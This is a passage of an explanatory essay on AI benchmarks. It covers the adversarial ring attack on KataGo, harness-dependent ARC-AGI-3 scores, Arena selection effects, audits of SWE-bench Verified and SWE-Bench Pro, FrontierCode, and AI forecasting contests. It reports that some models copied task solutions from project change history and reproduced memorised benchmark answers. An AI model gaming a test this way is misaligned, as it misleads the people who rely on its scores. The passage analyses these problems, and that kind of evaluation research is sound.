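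The researchers blocked that trick and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured it. The adversary won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without search, and 95.7 percent when KataGo used 4,096 "visits" per move, a measure of how far it searches ahead. At that setting KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Even when the unpatched program used ten million visits, the adversary won 72 percent. Training the adversary took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

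The adversary's 95.7 percent win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 540 Elo points, so a rating based only on those games would make the adversary the best Go player in the world. But amateurs beat the adversary, even though they lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo.

KataGo's high rating still predicted its results against ordinary opponents well. But the rating was an average over the opponents KataGo had played, and none of them had searched for this weakness. Human experts can now use the ring attack without a computer's help, so specially trained programs aren't the only opponents that can exploit the weakness.

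KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained that adversary further, and its win rate rose from 0 to 92 percent (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). They also ran nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to resist the latest adversary and the adversary learned to beat the new KataGo. The table gives some results against new attacks.

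| KataGo version | New attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | Two-stone gift by KataGo | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with more such training | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
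| After nine rounds of the arms race | Ring, from the arms race's final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |

In the first row, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then finds that the rules forbid the recapture it needs.

The repairs probably helped. The original adversary won 72 percent of games against an opponent using ten million visits, while the later ones won only 56 and 42 percent against opponents using far fewer. But none of the repairs removed the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which works quite differently, and the ring attack beat that too. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore positions that both sides misjudge.

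On this evidence, replaying the known attack is the wrong way to test a repair. The version of KataGo from the arms race lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the adversaries it had trained against, but a new adversary beat it in four games out of five. Go players find the variants of the ring about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo seems to have to learn each one separately.

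### One model, two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games have no opponent and no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. Models are scored against human results instead. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public played the games before the launch. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. A model that takes more actions than the baseline counts as less efficient, so it earns less for solving a level by trying everything than by working out how the level functions.

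A score of 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 is well above a typical person's performance. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent. Both figures can be right because the first means only that people have solved each game, and the average tester presumably left some levels unfinished and was slow on others.

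In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same private games: 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The difference came mostly from the harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and summarises long histories, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

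| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Astra's reasoning effort makes a large difference on the Standard harness but hardly any on the Provider Adapter.

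OpenAI had argued for its own settings in July, before Astra's release. It complained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest observations once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to keep working out the game again. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI argues that tests should use these settings because its products do. At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported only the 99.9 percent score and said the model had reached the benchmark's ceiling.

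ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, one to compare models under identical conditions and the other to show how well a model does with the help its maker built for it. It called Astra's result a major milestone, and found that Astra at maximum effort on the Provider Adapter took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. But it doesn't claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world mostly lacks. It also expects a future general intelligence to manage on the Standard harness.

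Both positions are reasonable, and anyone deciding whether to use Astra should probably care more about the 99.9 percent. Measuring progress, however, requires keeping the harness the same. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that the most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9 percent against 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and TNW admits it printed that comparison too. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which the gain was 55 percentage points, not 92. That is still very large for models released about two months apart.

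Whether the benchmark is saturated also depends on the harness. Astra scores close to the maximum with the Provider Adapter, but the Standard harness still leaves room for a better model to score higher. The games' rules determined the result of every level under both harnesses.

### When a vote counts as a win

Bradley-Terry needs only a list of pairs and winners, and it works the same whatever a "win" is. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, applies it to users' votes between two anonymous answers. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* is the published code for turning such votes into ratings, and its examples also include professional basketball and a video game. (The Intelligence Index's Elo component goes a step further and has language models pick the winners.)

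On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had over 9.2 million votes on 427 models. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than the second-place model, so voters should prefer it in about 51 percent of comparisons between the two. The tenth-place model was only 26 points behind the leader, so it should win about 46 percent of their comparisons.

In basketball, the score determines the winner whether or not the spectators agree. On Arena, users' votes decide the winner, and no external standard checks them. A user may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, and the wrong answer then wins. The ratings can accurately measure what voters like, which is worth knowing about a chatbot, but they aren't externally adjudicated.

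Arena rankings also give companies a target to optimize for. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) studied two million Arena comparisons and found that a few companies had privately tested many unreleased variants and could publish only the best. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Many of the researchers disclose that they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

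Picking the best score from many variants inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good, because the winner usually got lucky. If ten identical models each have a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model twice under different names. It got 1,052 and 1,069 points, with four other models in between. Two different variants of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097.

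LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the uncertainty intervals of the identical models overlapped, so their difference was ordinary noise. It estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that this advantage shrinks to nothing as new votes come in. The estimate seems about right, since the standard error with 3,000 votes is roughly 6 points and the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggested much larger gains, up to around 100 points, but *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's side, points out that the result depended on how much variation they assumed between the variants.

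Luck is the smaller part of the problem. If the variants really differ, private testing finds the one that voters like best, and new votes will confirm its higher rating. LMArena considers this good because a benchmark should help companies find their best model. But private testing finds the best model only if voters prefer better models, which is what an outsider would want the rating to show. The software developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first reply did not address this point, and that discarding the other scores hides useful information about how well companies build models.

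Companies may also learn voters' tastes from the Arena data they receive. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70 percent Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the experiment doesn't show the same gain with human voters. That is fair, but the gain with human voters could still be large.

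LMArena disputes that it favoured large companies, and says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and is open to everyone. It still promised to mark retired models clearly and, if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, to label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in. Those changes deal with luck and secrecy, but they can't do much about selection for what voters like. A chess team that privately tests 27 programs and enters the strongest also gains an advantage, but it does so by finding a program that wins more games.

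## Software tasks: scores settled by running the code

Chess has rules that decide who wins, but no such rule decides whether a program is right, so the makers of a coding benchmark have to define success. They usually do this with tests, short programs that run the software and compare its behavior with the expected behavior. People choose what these tests check, as they did for Terminal-Bench, and most of the problems with coding benchmarks come from that choice.

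### One task, from bug report to verdict

*SWE-bench* (2023) introduced the best-known benchmark of this kind, a set of 2,294 software engineering (SWE) tasks from 12 popular open-source Python projects. These projects work in public on the website GitHub, where users report problems, developers propose changes to the code ("pull requests"), and maintainers decide whether to merge them into the official version. Each task pairs a report with the pull request that resolved it.

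One of the problems comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Someone reported that Django accepted usernames with a line break at the end. Its pattern for valid usernames ended in a dollar sign, which in Python matches both the end of a text and the spot just before a final line break. The developers fixed this by replacing the dollar sign in two places with a symbol that matches only the very end.

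A model that attempts this problem gets the text of the report and the repository (all the project's files) as it stood before the fix. It edits the code, and the benchmark's software applies those edits, called a patch, and runs two groups of tests that the model hasn't seen:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once someone has fixed the bug. Here, such a test could enter a name with a line break at the end and check that Django refuses it.
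- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the developers' fix, so a failure means that the patch broke something else. Ordinary usernames, for example, must still work.

The model solves the problem only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of problems it solves.

### From 2 percent to 80 percent

In 2023, the best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of the problems in SWE-bench, or about 45. Many of the unsolved problems were unfair because their descriptions were vague or their tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers per problem, and in August 2024 it published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. In early 2025 the best models solved 40 to 52 percent of these, according to METR (2026), a research institute that measures what AI systems can do. A year later the highest score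 was 80.9 percent.

The first and last of these figures come from different sets of problems, but this explains little of the rise. Even if all 45 problems that Claude 2 solved had been among the 500, it would have scored only 9 percent on that set.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the record rising only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or the benchmark. The company examined the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found that 82 of the problems (59.4 percent) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to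 solve.

In 49 of the problems, passing the tests required specific details of the code that the description didn't mention. In one, the task is to make diagrams from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show the types of variables. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't include that name. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails, because the tests stop with an error before they check anything.

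Another 26 problems had tests for features that the description left out. For example, one problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, is based on a pull request that fixed three bugs. The description covers one of them, but the tests cover all three. The other seven problems had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4 percent applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI picked because a good model kept failing them. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4 percent of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. Tests that reject correct code are probably much rarer among those, since o3 solved those problems consistently. The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that accept bad code. A problem with such tests is easy to "solve", so it would rarely have entered the sample.

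Models have solved some of the 82 faulty problems, so the highest possible score is above the 83.6 percent it would be if those problems were unsolvable. The record is just below 83.6 percent. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes the idea that this setting may have been added around Django 4.1, which the model could have learned from release notes in its training data.

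OpenAI also tested for contamination directly by giving GPT-5 the problems and their solutions, with up to 15 turns per problem to get three other models to reproduce memorized details. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each did so for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the username problem's description and fix from its identification number alone. This shows that some problems had leaked, but OpenAI doesn't report how many, so it is unclear how much of the 80.9 percent came from memorization.

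Contamination matters more when the tests are also too strict. A programmer who works only from the pylint report will probably fail the tests, while a model that remembers the original fix can pass them. On problems like this, a higher score may reflect more exposure to the answers rather than more skill.

OpenAI's models compete on SWE-bench Verified, and the company has an obvious reason to discredit a test on which a rival leads. Claude Opus 4.5 probably held the record, since *How Code is Evaluated in Benchmarks* gives its score as 80.9 percent. Using o3 to choose the sample wasn't neutral either, because it would have left out a faulty test that happened to suit o3 but not Claude. However, OpenAI had created the benchmark itself, named its own model among the contaminated ones, and published examples that anyone can check. The flaws are therefore real, but the exact percentage depends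 on the judgement of OpenAI's reviewers.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI. Others were also switching. The Center for AI Safety, for example, announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its public dashboard would now track the newer test.

SWE-Bench Pro was designed to avoid the faults of the older benchmark. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, human experts wrote out the requirements for each task, and the 731 public tasks come from projects whose licences might deter companies from training on the code. Another 276 come from start-ups' private code. The solutions are also longer, changing 107 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the SWE-bench Verified problems that METR sampled. At launch, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, solved 23.3 percent of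 the public tasks and 14.9 percent of the private ones.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified and later 45.9 percent on SWE-Bench Pro. *How Code is Evaluated in Benchmarks* treats this drop as proof that memorisation had inflated the first score. Memorisation may well explain part of the drop, but SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are also much larger, which would lower the score even of a model that had memorised nothing.

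In eight months the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher then made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks. In a second review, five engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark five months after making it.

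| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro (public) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 286 that a filter flagged |
| Found faulty | 82 | 200 (agents), 249 (engineers) |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 70%, 87% |
| Share of the whole set | at least 16.4% | 27.4%, 34.1% |

The two headline figures, 59.4 percent and about 30 percent, have different denominators, so they cannot be compared directly. SWE-Bench Pro had a larger share of faulty tasks by either way of counting, even though its headline figure is lower.

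The estimate for SWE-Bench Pro counts all 445 unflagged tasks as sound, so it is too low if the filter missed any broken ones. It could also be too high, because the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks and could consult the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion. Including some unflagged tasks in the review would have shown how often the engineers call an ordinary task broken.

Roughly 30 percent of the tasks are broken, so a score of 80.3 percent must include passes on some of them. By the agents' count, only 72.6 percent of the tasks are sound, which means at least 7.7 points of the score come from broken tasks. By the engineers' count, at least 14.4 points do. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little, and models may have guessed what other tests required from the surrounding code. Some models also copied the solution from a project's change history.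 Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because of this copying, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Still, broken tasks can't explain the whole rise. Even if the engineers were right and models went from failing every broken task to passing every one, that would add only 34.1 points. The other 22.9 points would have to come from sound tasks, on which the success rate would have risen by about 35 points. Copying or differences between harnesses could still have contributed to that rise.

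### Tests that are too strict and tests that are too loose

Running a test settles whether a patch passes it, but choosing which tests to run requires judgement. SWE-bench relies on the judgement of developers who wrote their tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues. They weren't trying to define every acceptable solution, and they could fix a bad test when it got in the way.

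Such tests can be too strict and fail good code, as in the pylint problem, or too loose and pass bad code, for example because they try only one of the situations in which a bug occurs. Overly strict tests lower scores and can make progress seem to stall before the models have reached their limit, while loose tests raise scores and can make a model look ready for work that it would do badly. The two errors can't be relied on to cancel out, because their balance can change as models improve or learn the answers.

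Tests that are too strict get more attention than tests that are too loose, because developers investigate when a good model fails but rarely when it succeeds. But there is evidence that loose tests are common. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original fix changed. *How Code is Evaluated in Benchmarks* cites a 2026 conference paper in which researchers ran the projects' complete tests instead and found that 7.2 to 8.4 percent of the accepted patches were broken. In OpenAI's July audit, the engineers named insufficient testing as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all SWE-Bench Pro tasks, while the agents put the figure at 4.1 percent.

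Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* reports that nearly a third of the tasks in three public collections have tests that accept a wrong patch. Companies use these collections to train models, not to compare them, so the figure doesn't apply directly to the benchmarks. It also shows only that a wrong patch can pass, not how often models submit one. But the weak tests did make training less effective, as models did better on unseen problems after Snowflake removed such tasks or strengthened their tests.

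### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

A patch can pass even a perfect set of tests and still not be good enough to use, because the code might be needlessly long or make later changes harder. To measure the difference between passing tests and being good enough to use, METR had four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 patches by five models as if deciding whether to merge them. The patches covered 95 problems, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by humans that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch.

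The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, although all of them had originally been accepted. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68 percent, so a rate of 34 percent would become 50 percent. Averaged over the five models, METR's figures imply that about 58 percent of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23 percent, or 33 percent after the adjustment. The gap between test results and adjusted acceptance was 24 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

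The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be from 55 to 81 percent, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty, but the gap is large throughout that range.

Some of the patches were rejected for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the reported problem, and the tests had missed these errors. The study also found that the main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which SWE-bench does not measure.

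METR is cautious about inferring the models' abilities from these results, because each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer would get comments and try again, and better instructions might prevent many of the rejections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The evidence on the speed of progress is also weak. Acceptance by maintainers seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only the models that had led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference.

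METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, from 27 problems, that had failed the tests, and would have merged a failed patch in only one of the 27. OpenAI found tests that reject correct code in many of the problems it examined, but it had picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and its engineers asked whether a correct patch *could* fail. METR looked at patches that had failed, most of which were probably wrong. Its maintainers could also have rejected a correct patch because it was badly written.

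### FrontierCode returns part of the verdict to a judge

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainers' question. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers also turned their standards into a rubric, or list of criteria, for every task.

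Ordinary tests check some of these criteria, and other programs check things such as whether a patch changes unrelated files. Models must often write their own tests, which the benchmark runs on the original, faulty code. They should fail there, because a test that passes hasn't detected the bug. A language model judges qualities that are hard to test, such as whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions.

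Some criteria are "blockers", which a patch must meet for the maintainer to merge it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, so FrontierCode is a small weighted index within each task, with weights that the maintainer chose. If readability counts for 20 percent, a patch that fails only on readability scores 80 percent, but it would score zero if the maintainer had made readability a blocker.

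In one task, the model has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning that a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of long warnings and an older command for the remaining lines. The user sees the same text either way, but the patch scored zero because the maintainer required the function for the whole message, as a blocker. The requirement is reasonable because if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the remaining lines of long warnings will not go there. An ordinary test could not have found this fault because the program's output is currently correct.

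FrontierCode also addresses the kind of strictness seen in the pylint problem. If a patch uses a different function name from the one in the tests, a language model can adapt the tests to the patch. This keeps good code from failing over a name, but a language model then influences even the part of the verdict that comes from running code. If it loosens the tests too much, a wrong patch can pass.

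Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) announced a harder version in October, with more blockers and larger tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 132 tasks, and Artificial Analysis runs each one three times for its own index. The table shows Cognition's scores for the same eight models on the old and new versions.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
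|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from 11 points to 28, although the models were the same. Cognition says that the new version separates models more clearly, which is true and useful, but the wider gaps come from the new tasks and criteria. SWE-2 is Cognition's own model, so the company, like OpenAI, has an interest in the result. The revision moved SWE-2 from third place to sixth, which doesn't suggest that Cognition designed the revision to help its own product.

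Results also vary with who runs the benchmark. IT之家 (2026) reports Artificial Analysis' scores as 28 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 25.7 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, whereas Cognition ranked the two models in the opposite order. (The article also wrongly says that maintainers score the patches; they only wrote the criteria.) Artificial Analysis uses its own harness, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as the judge, and it may have tested a newer version of the DeepSeek model. Any of these could explain the difference. Scoring by execution alone would rule out the judge as a cause.

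A written rubric has an advantage over asking maintainers directly, because it applies the same standard to every model. METR's maintainers rejected a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. But consistency doesn't make the standard objective, and Lu and colleagues accept that designing a rubric is inherently subjective.

### Testing the tests

Choosing the tests can't be objective in the way that running them is, but benchmark makers can check their choices. FrontierCode's task writers look for loose criteria by trying to pass with a deliberately lazy or wrong solution, and for overly strict criteria by writing a valid solution that differs from the reference. Lu and colleagues claim that FrontierCode has 81 percent fewer false positives (bad patches that pass) than SWE-Bench Pro. Elsewhere, their article applies the 81 percent to all misclassifications and makes the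 comparison with "other leading benchmarks", so it is unclear exactly what they measured.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) builds similar checks into a benchmark of 100 tasks whose criteria are mostly executable. The reference solution must score 1, and both the untouched code and a change that does nothing must score 0. Nearly half of the tasks also include alternative, lazy and adversarial patches that the grader must classify correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra 63.7, a gap that was not statistically significant. These two models also lead on FrontierCode 2.0, and this agreement is better evidence than either ranking alone because the benchmarks differ in tasks and grading. The scores themselves are less informative because Pigott selected tasks that are difficult for current models.

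*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) calls for every leaderboard to publish an audit trail that includes audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would be especially useful for SWE-Bench Pro, where it could show directly how much models had improved on the sound tasks.

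SWE-bench's tasks and tests are public, which let outsiders find its faults but also let the answers get into training data. Pigott compromises by releasing 24 tasks and keeping 76 private. Cognition said in June that it had no plans to release FrontierCode's tasks. This protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking whether the benchmark's criteria are too strict or too loose.

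## Forecasts and open mathematical problems: questions with no answer key

The answers to a public coding test already exist, so they can leak into training data. Questions that nobody can answer yet avoid this problem. CASP largely avoids it too by using unpublished protein structures, though the laboratory may already know the answer. In forecasting tests, models predict events that haven't happened yet, and their predictions are scored against what happens. In other tests, models look for proofs that no mathematician has found, and a computer program checks any proof they submit.

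### Scoring a probability

If a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast wasn't simply wrong. The Brier score deals with this by squaring the distance between the forecast and the outcome. If p is the forecaster's probability, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Answering 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who averages more than 0.25 has done worse than someone who answers 0.5 every time.

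Because the errors are squared, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they actually believe. If an event has an 80 percent chance, a forecast of 0.8 has the lowest average penalty of any forecast, 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. A forecast of 1 receives no penalty four times out of five but a full point the fifth time, which averages 0.2.

The outcome of a question doesn't reveal the correct probability, though. If an event forecast at 0.8 doesn't happen, the forecaster may have been wrong or just unlucky, and it takes many questions to tell which.

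### ForecastBench and the human forecasters of 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a detailed analysis by a pseudonymous author, describes how it works. Half of the 500 questions in each round are "market" questions from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where a crowd's bets or forecasts give each event a running probability, called the market price. A program generates the other half, the "dataset" questions, from public data such as share prices and economic statistics.

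The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and today's models answer different questions. Hard questions raise everyone's Brier score, so ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. For market questions in the main ranking, this estimate is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. If the price was 0.6 and the event happened, the market's score is 0.16. A forecaster who said 0.7 scores 0.09, which becomes −0.07 after the adjustment, and a negative score means the forecast was more accurate than the market price.

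The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported an adjusted score of 0.081 for superforecasters across both kinds of question and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. The institute's later post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and projected that models would close it in November 2026, give or take most of a year.

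AI systems seem to have closed the gap with superforecasters early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, whose software searches for news and combines forecasts from several models. Its comparison with the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, which means that two equally accurate forecasters would quite often differ by at least this much through luck. The data therefore can't separate the two, though this doesn't prove they are equal. On market questions alone, Cassi's system scored 76.6 in August and the superforecasters 75.6, on an index that Epoch AI describes as running from 0 to 100, with 50 for an uninformed guess.

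The comparison also relies on human forecasts that are two years old. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) that the comparison isn't head-to-head, and that developers now know where the dataset questions come from and can train for them. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

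The published index has a stranger problem. If A is a forecaster's adjusted score and C is the average difficulty of the whole pool of market questions, then

Index = 100 × (1 − √(A + C))

From April to August 2026 the questions got harder and C rose by 37 percent. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, and their lead over the market price shrank from 4.0 index points to 3.3. A chart of the published index would show human forecasters getting steadily worse, even though the superforecasters had made no new forecasts and their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173.

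### Copying the market, and the weights nobody chose

Forecasters on ForecastBench see each market question's price from ten days before the due date. Dominus calculates that someone who simply submitted this price would score about 70.9 on the index. Of the 273 entries in the ranking, 204 scored no higher. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price, hardly better than answering 50 percent every time, and 68.1 with it, which is still below the score for copying the price.

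Nearly all of their margin over an uninformed guess therefore came from the crowd. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who also saw the prices, did better, scoring 5.7 and 4.7 points above the copying line. A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove that a model copied it, because about half of the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100, and any competent forecaster will end up near those prices.

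ForecastBench's overall score is a plain average of its market and dataset scores. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved, so each market question counted about nine times as much as a dataset question. If ForecastBench had averaged over all the questions instead, dataset questions would have made up 90 percent of the overall score. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May and passed them on market questions at the end of June, so the date of parity depends on how the two scores are weighted.

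In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters object that many of the questions concern weather, sports and finance, where fast access to data helps more than judgement does. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to publish this, but the Forecasting Research Institute agrees that language models may have an advantage on dataset questions. The choice of questions therefore weights the benchmark, even if no weights are stated.

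### Luck and slow answers

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars building the winner, which beat four start-ups that had together raised over $15 million.

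Either Liang is very good at this or luck played a large part, and the contest is too short to tell which. A season has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. If a perfect forecaster predicts fifty unrelated events that each have an 80 percent chance, the expected average Brier score is 0.16, with a standard error of 0.034. That error is larger than the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025. Giving everyone the same questions cancels some of this luck, since a surprise hurts most entrants at once.

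Related questions increase the standard error. If the fifty events came in ten groups of five that always turned out the same way, perhaps because each group depended on one war or one oil price, the standard error would rise to 0.076, and the contest would provide only as much evidence as ten independent questions. With hundreds of entrants, the winner has probably been lucky as well as skilled, much like the best of many variants on Arena.

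Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches, even though its author works with an AI forecasting company and had an incentive to present them as more significant. The human entrants may not have been the best available.

Metaculus runs a stricter comparison, in which a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

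| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to count as a human lead (p = 0.935), but four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot. Trends across the rows can mislead, since a line through the first four seasons would have suggested that AI forecasting was getting worse during a year when language models improved a great deal. Rankings among the bots are also uncertain. In the spring, the first and tenth bots were 5.7 points apart, while a typical confidence interval was about 8.5 points wide (*FutureEval Spring Results*).

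More questions would help, but they take time to resolve. ForecastBench waits 50 days before it ranks a new system, so GPT-5, which made its first forecasts on 31 August 2025, could not be ranked until 20 October. After two years, only 57 of the 90 market questions that the superforecasters answered had resolved. A test of five-year forecasts would be more useful to a government planning a power station, but nobody would still be using the tested models by the time the results came in.

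### What a proof checker settles

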